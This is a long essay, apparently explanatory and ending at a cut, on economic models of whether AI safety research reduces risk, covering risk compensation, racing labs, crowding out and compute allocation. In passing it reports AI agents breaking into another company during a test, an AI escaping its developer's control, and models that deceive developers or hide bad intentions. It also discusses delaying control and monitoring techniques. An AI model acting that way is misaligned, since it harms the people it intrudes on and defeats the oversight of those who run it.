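Trammell's model has one lab, which chooses a level of capability, *C*, covering both how capable its AI is and how widely the lab deploys it. Outsiders have already done an amount *S* of safety work. The lab does none of its own, so the outside work cannot crowd it out. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*), which is 100% if the lab builds nothing, falls as capability rises, and rises with safety work.

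The lab values a catastrophe at zero and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. It therefore chooses *C* to maximise

(C + k) × e^(−C/S).

One more unit of capability adds e^(−*C*/*S*) to this payoff by making survival more rewarding. It also subtracts (*C* + *k*)/*S* times that amount by making survival less likely. The two effects balance when (*C* + *k*)/*S* = 1, so the lab chooses *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is less than *k*, even a little capability lowers the payoff, so the lab builds none. Otherwise, the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

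| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen if *k* = 1 | Survival if *k* = 1 | Survival if *k* = 0 | Survival if *k* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 37% | 29% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 37% | 32% |

With *k* = 1, which means that people at the lab prefer life without AI to a catastrophe, safety work lowers the chance of survival. When *S* doubles from 2 to 4, the lab could double its capability *C* and keep survival at 61%, but it triples *C* instead. Half of its payoff at *S* = 2 is the value of life without AI, which it would have had anyway, so it has to triple *C* to double the total. With *k* = 0, the lab converts the whole safety gain into capability and survival stays at 37%. Survival rises with safety work only if *k* is negative, which means that the lab considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. Trammell thinks a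 positive *k* is more typical.

Extra safety work can raise or lower the chance of survival depending on whether it comes before or after the lab's decision. If outsiders double the safety work after the lab has chosen *C* = 1 with *S* = 2, the chance of survival rises from 61% to 78%, but if they double it before the lab chooses, the chance falls to 47%.

The lab isn't making a mistake, because by its own values, with *k* = 1, its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.9 as *S* goes from 1 to 2 to 4. The safety work backfires only for somebody who wants to maximise the chance of survival, as Trammell assumes, or who minds a catastrophe much more than the lab does. For example, an outsider who sets *k* at 10 would value the same outcomes at 10, 6.7 and 6.1.

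### Why the benefits of capability need a ceiling

If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of accidents by making flying popular. Once aircraft were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Airlines did not offset those gains by becoming more reckless, because passengers would have gained little from it. Trammell suggests they might have got a slightly cheaper ticket and saved a few minutes on the safety video.

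His basic model leaves this out because in it the lab's gains from capability have no limit. Suppose instead that the lab gains nothing from capability beyond *C* = 3, and that *k* is still 1. Survival falls to 47% as *S* rises to 4, exactly as before. But the lab then has no reason to build a more capable system, so additional safety work makes the same system safer. Survival climbs back to 61% at *S* = 6 and reaches 83% at *S* = 16.

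The effect of safety work depends on how much fear of an accident holds the developer back. Trammell's example of strong restraint is heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol partly because its dangers deter most people from using it. If heroin became only as dangerous as alcohol, he expects that more people would use it than now drink, and that it would kill more people than alcohol does now.

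A commenter doubted that AI developers were holding back much. If they go ahead at nearly full speed whatever the risk, safety work lowers the risk and they have little restraint to give up in response. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but thought this had a good chance of changing once AI could offer enormous benefits at a large risk. The commenter added that even when developers are restrained, much technical safety work also helps them agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead while the others wait.

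A regulator could also limit capability. If the limit were *C* = 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 would raise survival to 78% even though the lab moved last. A limit on capability therefore makes safety research more valuable in this model, and Trammell recommends such limits where compensation is likely to be strong.

The result does not depend on the particular survival formula. If survival is 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* is zero, the lab chooses a capability of √(*S*/3) and survival is always two-thirds. But the result does require safety work to make higher capability less risky, as it does in both formulas. Some research might help only with a modest system that the lab was going to release anyway. Suppose that, with *k* = 1, the lab can choose between a modest system with a benefit of 2 and an 80% chance of survival, and a powerful system with a benefit of 9 and a 20% chance. Their expected payoffs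 are 2.4 and 2.0, so the lab releases the modest one. If research raises the modest system's chance of survival to 90%, the lab still releases it and survival rises to 90%. If research instead raises the powerful system's chance to 30%, that system's payoff rises to 3.0, so the lab switches to it and survival falls from 80% to 30%.

### Different values or different beliefs

Another commenter objected to giving the lab its own utility function. Many safety researchers also expect huge benefits from safe AGI, and the commenter doubted that anyone could tell them apart from a lab's leaders by asking how much safety they would trade for capability. In the commenter's view, the two groups disagree mainly about how dangerous the systems are. Trammell thought he could tell them apart somewhat better than chance, but accepted that beliefs about the danger might well be the bigger difference.

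A difference in beliefs doesn't necessarily remove risk compensation. Trammell considers a lab that always thinks outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. It chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *k* = 1, the chance of survival is 37% at *S* = 1, 22% at *S* = 2 and 17% at *S* = 4. More safety work still lowers the chance of survival, and the lab is more reckless at every level of *S* than it would be with accurate beliefs.

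The objection is stronger against the claim that compensation is bad. A safety researcher who shares the lab's values and its estimate of the risk should welcome its decision to trade some safety for capability. If the lab is too optimistic, correcting its belief is better than doing more safety work. At *S* = 2, correcting the belief would raise survival from 22% to 61%, while doubling the safety work without correcting it would lower survival to 17%. This supports Trammell's suggestion that people who think a developer underestimates the danger should try to demonstrate it, for example by testing the developer's models for dangerous behaviour.

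The lab would compensate less if it underestimated how much new safety work reduces the danger. A researcher could in theory exploit this by making systems safer in secret, but a lab generally has to know about a method to use it.

### Safe enough to sell

A related argument is that a moderate amount of safety research is more dangerous than either very little or a great deal. One forum post gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby. Nobody would buy it, so its maker has to fix the problem before it can make money. But the fix might not prevent failures that could kill everyone, because those might appear only in a more capable system, or one that can tell when it is being trained. In that case, the research would have made the technology profitable without making it safe.

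In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) use the term "dangerous valley problem" for the problem of developers taking greater risks as safety improves. They advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support work that specifically reduces the risk of accidents or misuse, because alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) also has commercial uses.

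A simple example shows how the valley arises. Suppose a developer will release an AGI if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, although the public would want it below 1%. The developer has a higher threshold because it collects much of the profit but bears only a small part of the loss. With no safety research the chance is 60%, and the AGI stays in the laboratory. A moderate amount of research cuts the chance to 15%, and the developer releases it. Much more research would cut it to 0.5%. The risk that people actually face goes from zero to 15% and then to 0.5%. (The example assumes that an unreleased AGI harms nobody.)

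This argument resembles Yudkowsky's warning about people who wrongly believe their AI will be friendly, but it works even if the developer in the example has no false belief. It works only if that developer is the least cautious one. If another company would release an AGI at a 60% risk, the first company's restraint protects nobody, and the moderate research cuts the risk people face from 60% to 15%.

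The argument also depends on what partial success is worth. If an AGI is either safe or fatal and the problem is very hard, a little more research hardly improves the odds but may still bring a release forward. If each advance makes failures less severe, all research helps to some extent. If the problem is fairly easy and the outcome could go either way, the same research could be extremely valuable. The post's author recommended continuing while these questions remain open, since stopping a research programme is easier than starting one. A commenter thought stopping is often harder, because people whose salaries depend on a programme can be very hard to stop, especially when few others can judge its value.

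### Work that companies would have paid for

In the models so far, the lab does no safety work itself. Real AI companies fund some because it protects their brands and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies and well-funded non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done. Outside researchers may therefore be working on problems that a company would have solved anyway.

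In an equilibrium model from a September 2026 forum post, a company funds safety work until another dollar there earns it no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. Suppose it reaches that point when total safety work, including work by outsiders, is worth $100 million. If a donor supplies $10 million of exactly the work the company wants, the company spends only $90 million. Total safety work is unchanged, and the company has an extra $10 million for other purposes, which may include capability work.

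The donor's marginal effect on safety is then zero, but that doesn't mean all safety spending is wasted. If only half of the donor's work substitutes for the company's own, the donation replaces $5 million of company spending and adds $5 million. If the company would never have paid for any of the work, the donation replaces nothing. Outside work could even lead a company to spend more, for example by uncovering a fault that customers then want fixed.

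The September post concedes that people who care about preventing a catastrophe may do better work than a company would otherwise have bought, particularly if the company's other staff concentrate on safety measures that look good. It also concedes that some companies may spend more on safety than profit alone would justify. The author calls the harm from freeing up a company's money small because safety budgets are small, although published research can free money at every company that uses it. The author doesn't think donors have lost much by ignoring crowding out so far, since companies had little commercial reason to prevent extreme risks. The author thinks that reason has become stronger since July's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company during a test.

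The practical advice is that donors should avoid funding work that an AI company might produce itself within a couple of months, and could instead fund ambitious research with no immediate commercial use. The forum post about partial safety gives a reason companies underfund such research. Theoretical results that apply to many kinds of AI are available to every developer, so no company captures much of the benefit. By contrast, a company that stops its own chatbot from producing racist remarks keeps most of the gain.

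This advice conflicts with the aim of limiting risk compensation. In Trammell's model, a donor does better by making a modest system safer when its release is already certain, but that is also the system the company has the strongest commercial reason to fix itself. Work on much more powerful systems is less likely to replace company spending but more likely to lead a company to build one. Trammell recognises this conflict and treats weak compensation as one of several considerations.

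### Fewer warning signs

The September post makes a second argument, which would apply even if a donor did increase the total amount of safety work. Visible failures raise awareness of risk among companies, governments and the public, who then demand more safety. The extra safety prevents failures, so awareness fades and effort declines. The post compares this to a thermostat. Research that prevents a visible failure may save companies from having to act, and may weaken the case for regulation or an international treaty.

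How serious this is depends on how capable AI has become. The post describes an early period when AI could not take over the world even without special safeguards, a middle period when safeguards would be needed to stop it, and a last period when they would no longer work. During the early period, an AI that escapes its developer's control may do some damage but can't destroy civilisation, and the scare might lead governments to act in time. The post therefore suggests that companies should probably not yet adopt control techniques, which restrict and monitor an AI in case it is untrustworthy, but should have them ready for the middle period.

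Suppose a serious incident has a 10% chance of producing regulation that would not otherwise come, and that this regulation would cut the chance of a later catastrophe by five percentage points. The incident would then reduce the expected risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Safety work with a 20% chance of preventing the incident gives up a fifth of that reduction, or 0.1 points. The work is still worth doing if it directly reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.1 points, even before counting the damage from the incident itself.

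The argument therefore succeeds against a piece of safety work only if incidents tend to produce useful regulation and the work does little about later dangers. Both conditions might hold for research that only improves the behaviour of current models. But a government could respond to an incident with poor rules or none. The September post itself suggests that the world might be better prepared for pandemics if well-funded groups had been campaigning before Covid-19. If so, even a global disaster was not enough by itself to bring about adequate preparation.

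This calculation leaves out some drawbacks of waiting. An incident could injure people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody can guarantee that it will stay small. Companies would also have to know when the early period was ending, and leave enough time to install and test their controls. The author is unsure how long installation takes or when companies should begin, and expects great uncertainty about whether AI could take over. Adopting safeguards too early costs a company some money and might prevent a minor incident that would have led people to take the danger more seriously, but adopting them too late leaves it without protection when it needs it.

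The author also calls the harm from suppressing warnings slight. Without the safety work, smaller incidents might occur earlier and prompt companies to do much the same work, preventing the larger incidents anyway. The thermostat also doesn't work smoothly, because problems can go undetected and governments can overreact or underreact. It responds to how safe AI looks, so an AI that hides its bad intentions might reduce safety effort.

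Researchers can produce some warnings without waiting for an accident. An evaluation in which a model tries to deceive its developer can alarm a government without hurting anyone. The author has mixed feelings about such tests in the early period because they may also help the developer fix the problem before it becomes a public incident. But that objection seems weak if researchers publish their findings, since the public then gets the warning as well as the fix. A private test is easier to criticise because it may prevent the incident without informing anyone outside the company.

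A critic of safety teams inside AI companies makes a similar argument about reputation. The critic thinks these teams improve their employers' image more than their actual safety, which weakens support for restrictions. Someone replied that outsiders can barely tell a good safety team from a bad one, so doing the work badly would sacrifice real safety and leave the company's reputation almost intact. This reply supports doing good work on such a team more than it supports joining one, because the team's existence may still reassure people.

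### Methods that only careful labs adopt

Safety research can also affect which developer leads. Another forum post argues that, if safety methods are optional, careful labs will adopt them and slow down while reckless labs carry on. More capable labs attract more investment and have better AI to help with their research, so a small lead grows. The author concludes that strong safety research with weak regulation would produce a more reckless leading lab than any other combination of research and regulation.

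Suppose a careful lab and a reckless lab start with equal capability, and the reckless lab doubles its capability every year. If the careful lab's existing checks slow its rate of growth by 5%, it will have about 90% of its rival's capability after three years. If new research leads it to adopt checks that slow its growth by 20%, it will have about 66%. If the checks were enforced on both labs, both would slow down and neither would gain a lead by skipping them.

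The author thinks the claim that caution slows a lab may be the weakest part of the case, and notes that the leading labs have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety. Safety checks do use computing power, and a failed check can force a lab to retrain a model. A careful lab may also refuse profitable contracts. But safety can attract customers, and some research makes existing checks more efficient. If a more efficient method cut the careful lab's slowdown from 5% to 2.5%, the research would help the lab keep up, leaving it with about 95% of its rival's capability after three years.

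Uneven adoption is therefore a reason to worry about methods that are expensive to use. Companies adopt cheap methods that improve their products even without regulation, but they also have the most reason to pay for developing those methods themselves. A donor can avoid both problems by funding research that no company would pay for but any company would adopt once it existed. The case for funding a method that is valuable but expensive to use is stronger if somebody also works to make it compulsory.

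### Evidence from roads, races and AI

Economists and safety researchers have studied risk compensation mostly on roads. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Later studies often found little or no such effect. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, deny that road-safety research had validated the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk constant.

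Trammell thinks compensation is usually partial, so most safety improvements still help. He reports stronger evidence of it in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can decide a race. This fits his U-shape, since ordinary drivers gain little from extra recklessness and racing drivers gain a lot. How much an AI company resembles a racing driver depends partly on how closely it is competing with others.

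Trammell knew of no estimate of the size of the effect for AI. He suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models, but he does not measure how many releases it changed. Companies may take years to respond to safety work, so a researcher can't rule out compensation because nothing sped up within a month of a safety paper.

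*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a calibrated model of three racing labs to estimate how much of the benefit of safety research is lost when labs respond by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs don't respond, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. If they do respond, they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from observations of companies, but they show that the labs' response can offset a substantial part of the gain without making safety work harmful.

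*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from an experiment with people. Participants often chose unsafe development even when their private risk could reach 90%. People taking that much risk have less room to become more reckless when safety improves. But their choices in a short game may be weak evidence of how a company would act when facing a real catastrophe.

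The evidence on crowding out is also indirect. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts the companies' published safety papers by approach and considers which kinds of research the companies have incentives to do. This can help a donor find neglected subjects, but it can't show what the companies would have done if outsiders had done more or less safety research. Showing that would require comparing the companies' budgets and plans before and after outside money arrived.

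## Models of competing developers and divided compute

The lab in Trammell's model has no rivals, so it weighs safety against capability by its own values alone. A lab in a race must also consider who will finish first if it slows down. Results from several models of such races differ on whether more money or more information makes a race less dangerous.

### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success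 at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

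s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

Information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its own to stay ahead. If everybody knows everybody's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winning AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The model's formulas give these overall risks when *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

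| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. At *µ* = 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

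Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity, for example through joint projects. With five teams that know nobody's capability, halving *e* lowers the risk from 60% to 20%. Safety research could do as much by making precautions less of a handicap. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by half as much, the race is equivalent to one with twice the *µ*, and the risk again falls to 20%. The teams can't use the gain to build a more powerful AI, as Trammell's lab could, because they are all trying to build the same thing. The model also has no dates, so it can show whether the first AI is likely to be safe but not whether safety work makes that AI arrive sooner.

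### More firms and richer firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models when AGI arrives. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

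Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it, and extra resources make AGI safer. Above that number, the expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway, and extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

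In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains why firms would enter a race with a negative expected value. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. The account also uses this to explain why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that applied to all of them would relieve pressure that none can escape alone.

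This gives a new reason to care about crowding out, because money that a donor frees for a company is much like extra resources, which always hasten AGI in this model. The freed money might still reduce the danger if only a few firms are racing, but not if many are.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a model built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, gives a different condition under which extra resources help. In the model, AI developers buy compute (computing power) and divide it between safety and performance. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute improves safety only if an equal increase in both kinds of spending raises safety relative to performance. If systems become much harder to make safe as they become more capable, cheaper compute makes the outcome worse.

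According to the summary, donors also should not assume that the most careful developer is the best one to help, because subsidizing a careful developer can encourage its competitor to take more risk to catch up. Helping the careful developer is usually better if the competitor thinks the danger is close to zero, but the answer is unclear when the two developers' beliefs differ less. The summary favors conditional subsidies, such as a discount on compute for developers that pass a safety audit.

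### Keeping to the pace of safety research

In these models the developers choose once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

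The firms can race at full speed or advance along the threshold at speed *g*. Suppose the hazard rate is *λ* everywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, each gains an extra 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When *λ* is below that figure, the extra growth outweighs the danger and the firms won't keep to the safe pace.

A firm whose rival will race regardless loses more by slowing down, because it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth while its rival's capability still rises. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

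Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up less growth. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and a hazard rate of 0.3, the effect is large:

| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Pacing possible if *λ* is at least | Racing possible if *λ* is at most | Outcome at *λ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

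Faster safety progress eliminates the race in this example because danger jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold. If *g* is close to 1, even a firm at full speed pulls away from the threshold very slowly. The reward for racing shrinks, but the danger shrinks roughly in proportion, so racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1.

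For example, if *α* and *β* stay as before, the firms' discount rate is 3 and the hazard rate rises by 3 for each unit of distance, then racing and pacing are both equilibria at *g* = 0.5 and at every higher speed short of 1. After two units of time, the probability that a race has led to disaster is 95% if *g* = 0.5, but only 6% if *g* = 0.99. Safety research can therefore greatly reduce the risk of disaster even when no firm slows down because of it.

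In this model, greater danger encourages restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds no such effect in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. If one player waits, the other deploys its AGI, and each player loses the same amount in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. The loss therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting, and only the prize affects the choice. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't delay deployment. It only widens the range of situations in which players deploy an AGI with negative expected value, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

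The two models differ over whether a rival would hold back too. If it would, a campaign that convinces both firms of the danger can end the race. If it wouldn't, two thoroughly convinced firms will go on racing. Tan's remedies are to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage, or to share the winner's prize, since both change a firm's reward for going first. (A firm can't pay damages after an extinction, so liability would have to work by deterring it beforehand.)

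Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information. If firms can hide their newest systems for some time before deployment, one of them can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if this lag is short, so outside evaluators who reveal what each firm has built can help sustain it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose once and can't punish a rival for cheating, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. A donor who funds monitoring would therefore want the companies to have agreed on how to respond if one speeds up.

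### Who gives up the compute

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't change *g*. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks what must be given up to learn faster, and who should give it up. In the model, a single lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. At these shares, the lab takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the top human experts. Its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator can move compute into safety research from either of the other two uses.

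If the compute for safety comes from the share used to serve customers, capability research continues as before and each new level of capability arrives on its original date. If it comes from capability research, each level arrives later, but the delay is limited because that research has diminishing returns and the lab's compute keeps growing. Halving the research share delays the level originally due at the end of the 18 months by only 4.1 months.

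Safety research in the model builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−*S*). With a safety share of *s*, the stock grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)).

Half of the original learning therefore needs no compute of its own and comes with time, for example from studying models already in use. The rest has diminishing returns to compute, so tripling safety's share of compute speeds up learning by a little over a third.

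These formulas can be used to compare moving compute into safety research with slowing down. The table covers a shift of 9.8 percentage points of compute, the most that customers can give up at a constant rate under the limit Gan uses in the main comparisons.

| Change in the use of compute | Months to finish | Danger at the end, relative to having no safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 21% |
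| From customers to safety research | 18.0 | 12% |
| From capability research to safety research | 19.2 | 11% |
| From capability research to customers | 19.2 | 19% |

The last row is a postponement with no additional safety effort, and it achieves little because five weeks is not much time in which to learn. Moving compute from customers to safety research has no effect on the dates but leaves much less danger when the most capable system arrives. The model has no single moment at which a safe method is ready, so the change of order is a matter of degree here, with more of the safety knowledge coming before the dangerous systems. Moving compute from capability research to safety research produces both effects. (The percentages are not probabilities of catastrophe, which also depend on the danger at earlier stages and on how long the lab spends at each.)

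A charitable donor usually controls neither the lab nor its compute, but the distinction still applies to the donor's money. A grant that rents chips that ordinary customers would otherwise have used resembles the case in the second row. A grant that hires researchers away from capability work resembles the case in the third, if the lab can't replace them.

Under Gan's limit, customers can lose up to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. It is best to do more of the safety research early, because knowledge gained then protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less while the lab has less compute and weaker models to serve them with. This plan lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the original probability is lower. The accumulated danger is roughly halved in both cases. Rules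 that also cut capability research lower the probability by at most one more percentage point for the same loss of services.

### When capability research should pay

In the baseline, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces the accumulated danger by 25% more than one taken from customers, because knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of capability. Taking it from customers still often comes out better in Gan's comparison, which also counts lost services. Slower capability research makes customers wait longer both for better models and for the compute that the research will free up when it finishes.

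Whether the second delay matters depends on how much of that compute customers could use. If they could use all of it, their share would jump to 95% when the research is finished, so a delay would mean a large loss of service. Taking compute from customers would then remove 0.084 units of danger per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research. If customers could use no more than their original 45%, the figure for capability research would rise to 0.111, making it the better source of compute. The two sources are equally good when customers' share after the research is 63.5%, which Gan calls the funding threshold.

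The threshold rises as the regulator takes more compute from customers, because each further cut removes compute that they value more. If they may lose 34.5% of their services, the threshold passes 100%, and capability research should give up compute no matter how much customers could use later. A donor who cares only about survival would not use the threshold, since it measures danger in terms of customer services. Under the baseline figures, that donor would prefer to take the compute from capability research and accept the delay.

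The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute. Gan cites Anthropic's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that capability research would then be the cheaper source. That is plausible, but the 73% also includes safety research and internal use. In Gan's list of inputs, paying customers' share is at most 27% to 38%. At 38%, only 62% is left for everything else, slightly less than the 64% required.

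These dates assume that safety research does nothing for capability. If a quarter of the additional safety compute also works as capability research, Gan's formula implies that taking the compute from customers would bring the most capable system about eight days closer, instead of leaving its date unchanged. If all of that compute did, the system would arrive a month sooner. With a quarter also working as capability research, taking the same compute from capability research would still postpone the system, but by 0.9 months instead of 1.2.

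A month is small compared with the reduction in danger, but capability spillover also makes it harder to write rules in advance. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before knowing how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capability. Spillover changes how much the regulator loses under each rule, and therefore which rules it can accept.

### Where the risk figures come from

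The fall from 75% to 51% looks more precise than it is. The 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. In the same example, the group judged that a strict regime of safety assessments would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause has this effect. The model can't provide evidence that safety research is productive, because Gan assumed that it was.

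The comparison between the two sources of compute also depends on Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is. If it were less than about a sixth as productive, taking compute from capability research would reduce the danger by less than taking it from customers would. Slower progress means more months spent with dangerous systems, and the lab would learn too little in those months to offset the added danger.

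In a footnote, Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for having checked all of its output. Other economists could find a mistake in the algebra by repeating it, but they can't check the assumed risks that way, and those matter more to the result.

### Several labs and a much longer delay

Gan's single-lab model includes no rivals, only a deadline that keeps the lab from falling more than 12 months behind schedule. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three racing labs, and delay looks far more valuable there. The racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety would lower that probability to 53.6%. If the labs instead accepted a common limit on capability research that served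 their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 4.1%.

The long delay works so well because safety research continues throughout. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast, while a 69-month period gives the labs nearly four times as long to learn. But the formula that links research shares to dates implies that, to get this delay, the labs would have to cut capability research from half of their compute to about 0.06%, which is close to a complete halt.

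A lab that adopted the limit alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly. The Harris School of Public Policy account also predicts that competitors will slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* shows that giving money to a careful lab can have the opposite effect, because a richer competitor is harder to catch. A donor who wants to change a race may therefore do better to pay a lab to limit its speed than to fund it to compete.

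Sharing discoveries could also slow the race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. The effect would be smaller in practice, because companies publish late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out the help that open publication would give foreign rivals.

### What outside money can change

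The models differ in what they let developers and donors do about safety.

| Model | What developers or regulators choose | What determines safety | What outside money could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each team's precautions | The winner's precautions | The cost of precautions and the enmity between teams |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Each firm's split between speed and safety | Resources devoted to safety | The firms' resources |
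| Fudenberg and Koh | Each firm's speed | A threshold rising at a fixed rate | The fixed rate, from outside the model |
| Gan, on one lab | The uses of the lab's compute | Time and the safety share | The safety share and what gives way to it |
| Gan, on competing labs | Each lab's share of capability research | Time, with the safety share fixed | Little, unless the safety share rises or the labs accept a limit |

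A model with a fixed rate of safety progress can show the value of faster progress but not how much money that would take. A donor can use Fudenberg and Koh's result only with a separate estimate of how much a million dollars adds to *g*. Gan's model of one lab links compute to safety knowledge, but Gan assumes this link, and half of the learning happens without additional spending.

None of the models can show how a real firm would respond. Economists have not measured one company's enmity towards another, or what it would give up to avoid a shared disaster. In several of the models, firms also agree about how dangerous AI is, but real developers disagree. If one firm thinks the hazard is 0.05 and another thinks it is 0.3, Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs would imply different choices for each, and one firm may not keep to a safe pace that suits the other.

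Even the present division of compute is uncertain. Gan reports that safety accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. If that share rose, the company's accounts might show whether the extra compute came from serving customers or from capability research, and so whether the company had postponed its next system. The accounts would be less informative if some experiments counted as both safety and capability research.

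## Whether appeals and money have redirected scientists

The 2011 estimate assumed that 100 good papers would persuade 30% of AI researchers. This is one of its shakiest inputs, and a commenter asked whether anyone had ever changed what a discipline pays attention to by funding papers. The closest precedents in other sciences are the appeals for restraint that physicists made in 1939 and biologists made in 1974. An economist has also estimated how much money it takes to move medical researchers to a new topic. Within AI, surveys show growing support for safety research, but support doesn't necessarily change what researchers do.

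### Szilard asks physicists to keep a secret

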